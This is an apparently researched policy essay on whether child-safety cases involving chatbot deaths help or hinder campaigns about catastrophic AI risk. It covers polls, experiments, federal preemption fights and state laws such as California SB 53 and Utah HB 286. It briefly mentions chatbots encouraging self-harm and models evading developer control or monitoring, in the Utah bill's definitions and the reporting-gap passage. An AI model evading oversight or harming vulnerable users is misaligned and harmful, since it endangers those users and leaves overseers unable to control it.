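In June 2025, before the news of Adam Raine's death, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that 60% were concerned about AI disrupting relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. But when respondents ranked the problems facing them, they put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

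It is less clear whether concern about losing control of AI has changed, because the sources disagree. The paper says it has held steady at around 60% in various polls, and cites a 2023 British government survey and Seismic's own. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says Seismic found that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years.

The paper describes only one round of Seismic fieldwork, which can't show a two-year fall, so the 67% probably comes from an earlier survey. The comparison is fair only if both surveys used the same question and sampled similar people. The 36% and 60% figures also conflict, though they describe roughly the same time. Different question wording might explain the gap, since someone can be concerned about loss of control without choosing it from a list of worries. The evidence for either the steady trend or the collapse is too weak to support an argument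 about whether extinction warnings have backfired.

The paper's data on Google searches, which run from August 2021 to September 2025, are more informative about attention. Searches for "AI extinction" rose to a low peak in late May 2023, when the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared. The international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news in April 2023 of a Belgian man's death, in October 2024 of Sewell Setzer's and in August 2025 of Adam Raine's. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the news of Raine's death.

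That is the best sign in this research that chatbot deaths raised the salience of regulation itself. It is inconclusive, because people also search for a lawsuit out of curiosity, and the paper calls the data illustrative. Google's charts show relative popularity, so one very large spike makes everything else on the chart look small. People frightened by superintelligence might well search for that word, which the paper did not track.

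People can also worry about AI and still use it. *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*, a 2026 King's College London poll, found that 41% of the public were afraid of AI and 48% would rather avoid it, but 43% expected to use it in future, while 26% did not.

### Whether one danger crowds out the other

If the distraction charge is right, people who read about one danger should worry less about the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

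Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. A second read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

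The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm rose slightly.

One result in the second experiment did look like distraction. Readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, instead found a rise of 0.11 points, and the published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way. A large drop is therefore unlikely, though a very small one remains possible.

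Participants consistently thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, but they rated the two about equally for impact if they happened. Taken literally, that puts human extinction level with biased algorithms and misinformation. Perhaps many people did not picture everyone dying, or perhaps they rated every harm so high that the scale left little room to rate extinction higher. An advocate who says "existential risk" should not assume that the audience takes it to mean everyone would die.

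This is good evidence against the older distraction charge, but only as it applies to people's concern. It does not settle whether the two dangers compete for attention, because participants could rate both highly. A ranking would have made them put one above the other, which is closer to how legislators must divide their limited time.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments do not settle the newer charge that chatbot cases distract from catastrophe. They chart the existential-risk ratings of the group that read about immediate harms, but their written analysis covers only the effect of the existential headlines. Anyone could run the reverse comparison with their published data, but it would be an imperfect test because the experiments took place months before the news of Sewell Setzer's death, and the immediate harms were things like bias, misinformation and job losses. Neither the American ranking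 nor, by the available accounts, the British trial tested whether a story about a teenager's death makes people more or less worried about losing control of AI.

Searches for "AI extinction" rose in August 2025, alongside a much larger rise in searches for "AI suicide". Trippenbach and his co-authors treat the first rise as a side effect of the second. If they are right, attention to a chatbot death increased attention to extinction rather than displacing it. But one spike cannot show how many of the people searching became concerned, or whether the same people searched for both terms.

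### Whether autumn 2026 overtakes these results

All three studies predate the autumn of 2026, when warnings from the heads of AI companies spread widely. In late 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* found no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk. But worry about extinction is no longer confined to specialists. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

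It is less clear that concern has risen. The earlier figure of around 60% came from different questions, some of them asked in other countries, and "somewhat or very concerned" covers both people who are deeply worried and people who are agreeing out of politeness. The poll also asked about the danger directly. A question about salience would instead ask people to name the country's most important problem, and 73% could be concerned about human survival even if hardly any of them named AI.

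The gap between concern and mobilisation may have widened. If most Americans already worry about survival, a message that raises concern a little further achieves less than one that gives people something to do about it. Jobs topped the American ranking but scored only 58 on the British index, so a widespread worry doesn't necessarily get people to act.

The rankings could still change. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests that tension over global security helped the weapons messages and that the Grok scandal made British participants angrier about harm to children. If a few weeks of news can do that, months of warnings from the people who build AI might strengthen the extinction message. Those warnings also remove one excuse for dismissing the danger, that the companies seem unworried, but the lack of a victim to picture remains an obstacle.

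Campaigners have also been trying to reach people who would never read a paper on AI risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that groups worried about AI escaping human control were recruiting online creators, including some who normally make videos about romance novels, climate change and tech tips. Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* describes a similar effort, a bootcamp, as an experiment in releasing TikToks to see which ones work with the public. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the Future of Life Institute has spent millions on paid media about AI risk.

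View counts measure only how often such videos were played, and a paid view is weaker evidence of interest than one somebody sought out. A national poll could not separate the videos' effect from that of the company leaders' warnings, because both reached the public in the same year. A campaign could measure its videos' effect by showing them to a random half of an audience and then counting how many people in each half wrote to their representatives.

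## What campaigns and laws since 2025 show

On 1 July 2025, eleven weeks before the parents testified, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Child-safety groups and people worried about catastrophe both opposed the freeze, and the vote is good evidence that they can win together. Laws that bind frontier developers are harder to trace to pressure from parents.

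### Blocking federal preemption

The freeze would originally have lasted ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who later spoke at the hearing, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz of Texas. It exempted laws protecting children online, a first attempt to win over child-safety advocates this way. Critics, including child-safety groups, said the wording still left those laws vulnerable. Blackburn dropped the deal almost immediately and moved to delete the freeze.

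But the margin overstates the coalition's influence. Few senators had anything to gain by defending the freeze once the compromise collapsed, and state officials of both parties had opposed it for their own reasons, so the vote doesn't show that the freeze would have survived without the child-safety groups.

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. Child-safety groups wrote to President Trump to object, and Congress left the provision out. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. An order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but this one directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened some states' broadband funding. It also directed officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave child-safety laws in place.

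That exception applies to the proposed federal law but not to the task force or the funding. According to an opinion piece in Deseret News (2026), David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, gave a broader assurance that the administration would not use its new powers against child-safety rules.

### The trade offered in 2026

In June 2026, the White House offered to support bills on children's online safety and deepfakes if Congress overrode some state AI laws, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) gave the terms as a three-year block on state AI regulation in return for the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which concerns AI copies of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn, who had defeated the 2025 freeze, led the negotiations. IAPP reported that her office promised the deal would not include "blanket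 preemption".

Leicht had aimed his proposed trade at people worried about catastrophe. The White House offered a similar one to the other half of the coalition, child-safety advocates. Those who met its officials asked for narrower preemption and said their groups would join a deal only if strong federal rules replaced the state laws they would lose on the same topics. Because that condition covers only child safety, a deal could meet it and still override state rules for frontier developers. An exemption for child safety could therefore split the coalition.

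It had not done so by the summer. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) described resistance from lawmakers, advocates and administration officials who wanted different things. On 20 July Trump met Cruz and Blackburn but did not give her package a final endorsement, according to IAPP. Meanwhile, the leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee were trying to put their own online-safety measures in the next defence bill. If child-safety groups can get a law through the defence bill, they have less reason to accept preemption in exchange for one.

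A House proposal came closer to Leicht's trade. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July they introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. Capitol Releases says the sponsors narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of feedback, and that Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill. But another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* to the remaining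 preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists one action since the bill was introduced, its referral to House committees. As of December 2026, federal preemption therefore still consists of an executive policy and bills that have not become law.

### Unanimous committees and unfinished bills

Child safety unites Congress more than most subjects do. On 30 April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, Senator Hawley's bill on children and chatbots. Bereaved parents watched the vote, according to his office (Senator Hawley's office, 2026, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*). In June the House overwhelmingly approved a package on children's online safety (PYMNTS, 2026, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide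 Clouds Prospects*). In August a Senate panel unanimously backed the Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The Senate Commerce Committee also unanimously approved a second chatbot bill, the CHATBOT Act (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*).

Votes have been much easier to win than laws. The House and Senate wanted different versions of some of these measures. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that in mid-November advocates were looking to the defence bill for a way to act before the session ended. The measure already in the Senate's amendment would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms, but it would not regulate companion chatbots, let alone frontier models. Every committee has agreed that something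 must be done for children, but the two chambers have not settled whose bill should pass or what other measures should pass with it.

States have moved faster. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August. Ambrose, who writes for a technology policy think tank, argues that many copy age checks and bans that failed on social media.

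### What the laws require

The table compares the main chatbot and frontier measures, with Utah's HB 286 added because it tried to cover both dangers.

| Measure | Who it covers | Main duties | Shared safeguards | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Tell users they are talking to AI, follow a protocol for suicidal users, limit sexual content for known minors | Yearly reports, on suicide prevention only | In force since January 2026 |
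| California AB 1064 | Companion chatbots offered to children | Keep children off chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or sexual conduct | None in the final text | Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks and a report before each release, protect whistleblowers | Incident reports, and disclosure of any outside evaluation | In force since January 2026 |
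| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety plan | Incident reports within 72 hours | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027 |
| Federal GUARD Act | Companies that offer AI chatbots | No AI companions for minors, disclosure that the chatbot is not human, criminal penalties | None | Cleared Senate committee in April 2026 |
| Utah HB 286 | Frontier developers earning at least $500 million a year | Publish separate plans for catastrophic and child-safety risks | Outside assessment and incident reports for both risks | Died in the Utah House in March 2026 |

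Illinois also passed a frontier model safety bill in 2026, shortly before the Obernolte and Trahan draft appeared, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

SB 243 and SB 53 both require reports to the state, but California wrote each requirement for a different danger. A company can report every crisis in which a user talked about suicide without telling anyone that its model evaded monitoring, and vice versa.

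### Whether parents won the frontier laws

The dates suggest that the parents did not influence the passage of either bill. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. California's legislature gave final approval to SB 53 on 13 September, three days before the Senate hearing. The governors signed both bills after the hearing, so the parents could have influenced the signatures, but the order of events doesn't show whether they did.

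After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of experts for advice on frontier models, and SB 53 drew on their report. The bill's sponsors included Encode and the Secure AI Project, which work on risks from advanced AI. SB 243 moved through the same legislature separately, with Megan Garcia among its supporters.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September and SB 243 two weeks later. On the day he signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, the stricter chatbot bill, saying it might in effect ban children from using these products. This time, unlike in 2024, the catastrophe bill became law and the toughest bill about children failed, which is hard to reconcile with the distraction charge. The burden each bill placed on companies probably mattered more. SB 53 required disclosure, while AB 1064 would have stopped companies from offering some products to children.

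The frontier laws define catastrophe in terms of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and a legislator could vote for that without believing that AI might kill everyone. Their passage therefore doesn't show that leading with extinction risk works either. It owes more to a focus on disasters short of extinction, an approach that neither Yudkowsky and Soares nor the parents at the hearing were advocating.

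Hawley and Blumenthal come closest to showing that the same legislators will act on both dangers. On 29 September 2025, thirteen days after the hearing, they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit the most advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The tests would cover both loss of control and misuse by hostile actors. A company that released a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

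This bill is better read as a sign that some legislators distrust AI companies in general than as a result of the hearing. Its sponsors' general AI framework dates from 2023, and they introduced this frontier AI evaluation bill a month before their chatbot bill, the GUARD Act. Parents' testimony may strengthen that distrust, but the order of events doesn't show that the testimony created it.

More recent proposals have addressed the dangers separately. In October 2026 a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. On the same day the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for "catastrophic" risks, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported.

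### Utah's attempt to join the two

HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, put both dangers in one bill. In the version dated 28 January 2026, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) defined a "covered risk" as either a catastrophic risk or a child safety risk. A catastrophic risk meant a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, through:

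- help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carried out without meaningful human oversight
- the model evading the control of its developer or user

A child safety risk meant chatbot behavior toward a minor that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury or severe emotional distress.

The bill required a large developer to publish a plan for each risk, use outside assessors for each and summarise the results before releasing a new model. The developer also had to report incidents of either kind to the same state office within 15 days. A first violation could cost $1 million and each later one $3 million. Requiring assessments of both risks avoids relying on a child-safety audit to catch other dangers.

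Supporters presented it mainly as a bill about children. At the launch, TechBuzz News (2026) quoted Adam Billen of Encode on the tragedies families had already suffered. In a survey released with the launch, 90% of Utah voters supported making developers adopt safety protocols "to protect children". That wording gives little indication of how many wanted rules on weapons or loss of control. On the House floor, Fiefia told the story of a teenager named Adam and made the same accusation of a rushed release that Raine had made (UPR, *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*, 2026). Fiefia was using a chatbot death to argue for a bill that also covered frontier risks, as the hopeful version of the child-safety strategy predicts.

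Utah's HB 286 passed its committee unanimously, according to PYMNTS. The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs then sent the state's Senate majority leader a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), whose entire argument is one sentence calling the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* reported that officials also told Fiefia no changes would make the bill acceptable. The House majority leader had it set aside, and it never received a final vote.

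Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center told Axios (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026) that the memo had caused enough confusion to doom the bill. The memo probably did matter, but the same Senate leader, Kirk Cullimore, had already raised concerns in January. He told Deseret News then that the bill might conflict with the executive order and needed work so that it would not dictate how companies develop their models.

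In the same session, a narrower bill on companion chatbots passed the House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. The chatbot bill got further without frontier clauses, which fits Leicht's view that those clauses are a burden. But it still failed, so frontier clauses can't be the only reason such bills fail.

The White House's opposition also shows how a child-safety exception works in practice. Child protections lost whatever benefit the exception offered when they were combined with frontier rules, and the frontier rules still weren't exempt. Parents in another state might reasonably leave frontier models out next time.

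Opponents accused the bill's backers of using child safety as a cover for other aims. Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, a fiercely partisan newsletter article, calls the child-safety framing "mere window dressing" for rules modelled on California's SB 53. It cites campaign money that Encode gave Fiefia shortly before he introduced the bill, and funding from donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that has long taken extinction risk seriously.

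The bill's text supports part of this charge. The frontier duties were heavier, including reports every three months on the risks of models that a company uses internally. The bill would also almost certainly have missed Character.AI, the service Sewell Setzer used, because its child-protection duties applied only to frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. That gap is odd in a bill promoted by citing teenagers' deaths. But the bill would have covered ChatGPT, which Adam Raine used, and it imposed real duties concerning children. The supporters' publicity was lopsided, but the catastrophic risks were not secret, because any legislator could read about them in the bill's definitions.

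### When companies adopt the frame

AI companies can campaign on child safety too. In January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI merged their separate California ballot proposals on children and AI into a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It combined age checks and parental controls with independent audits of risks to children, but not of catastrophic risks. The audit requirement was a real concession from OpenAI, which the Raine family was suing, but the joint measure also gave the company a say in what the auditors would look for.

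OpenAI is not alone in this. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have been helping states write chatbot rules while seeking wording that exempts some of their key products. Companies can easily accept a frame that everyone else accepts, and the argument then moves to legal definitions that few parents will read. Frontier rules can also win industry support, as SB 53 did from Anthropic. Such support is at most a weak sign that a law will do little, but it does mean campaigners can't assume that a company that agrees about the danger also agrees about the remedy.

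### What extinction-led campaigns achieved

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI briefs members of Parliament on the risk of extinction from AI and asks them to support a statement that recognises this risk and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed it.

This is better evidence than the private praise Soares described, because the politicians put their names to a statement. It weakens the claim that extinction is too strange a subject for elected officials, whatever the message surveys found about voters. Still, signing a statement is much easier than voting for a bill that a large industry opposes, and the politicians who agreed to meet ControlAI may have been unusually receptive. The fairest American comparison is with the unanimous committee votes on child safety, where getting politicians' public support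 was also easier than passing laws.

Protest has been smaller, but it has brought the two sides together. On 28 February 2026 PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful models, marched through London with Pull the Plug, a group more concerned with AI's present harms. Turnout figures conflict, so the march is poor evidence of how many people either cause can mobilise, but it shows that organisers with different main fears can campaign together without agreeing which fear matters more. Neither group had to turn down a law it wanted, whereas American child-safety groups might have to do so to stand by the other side if the White House revives its offer.
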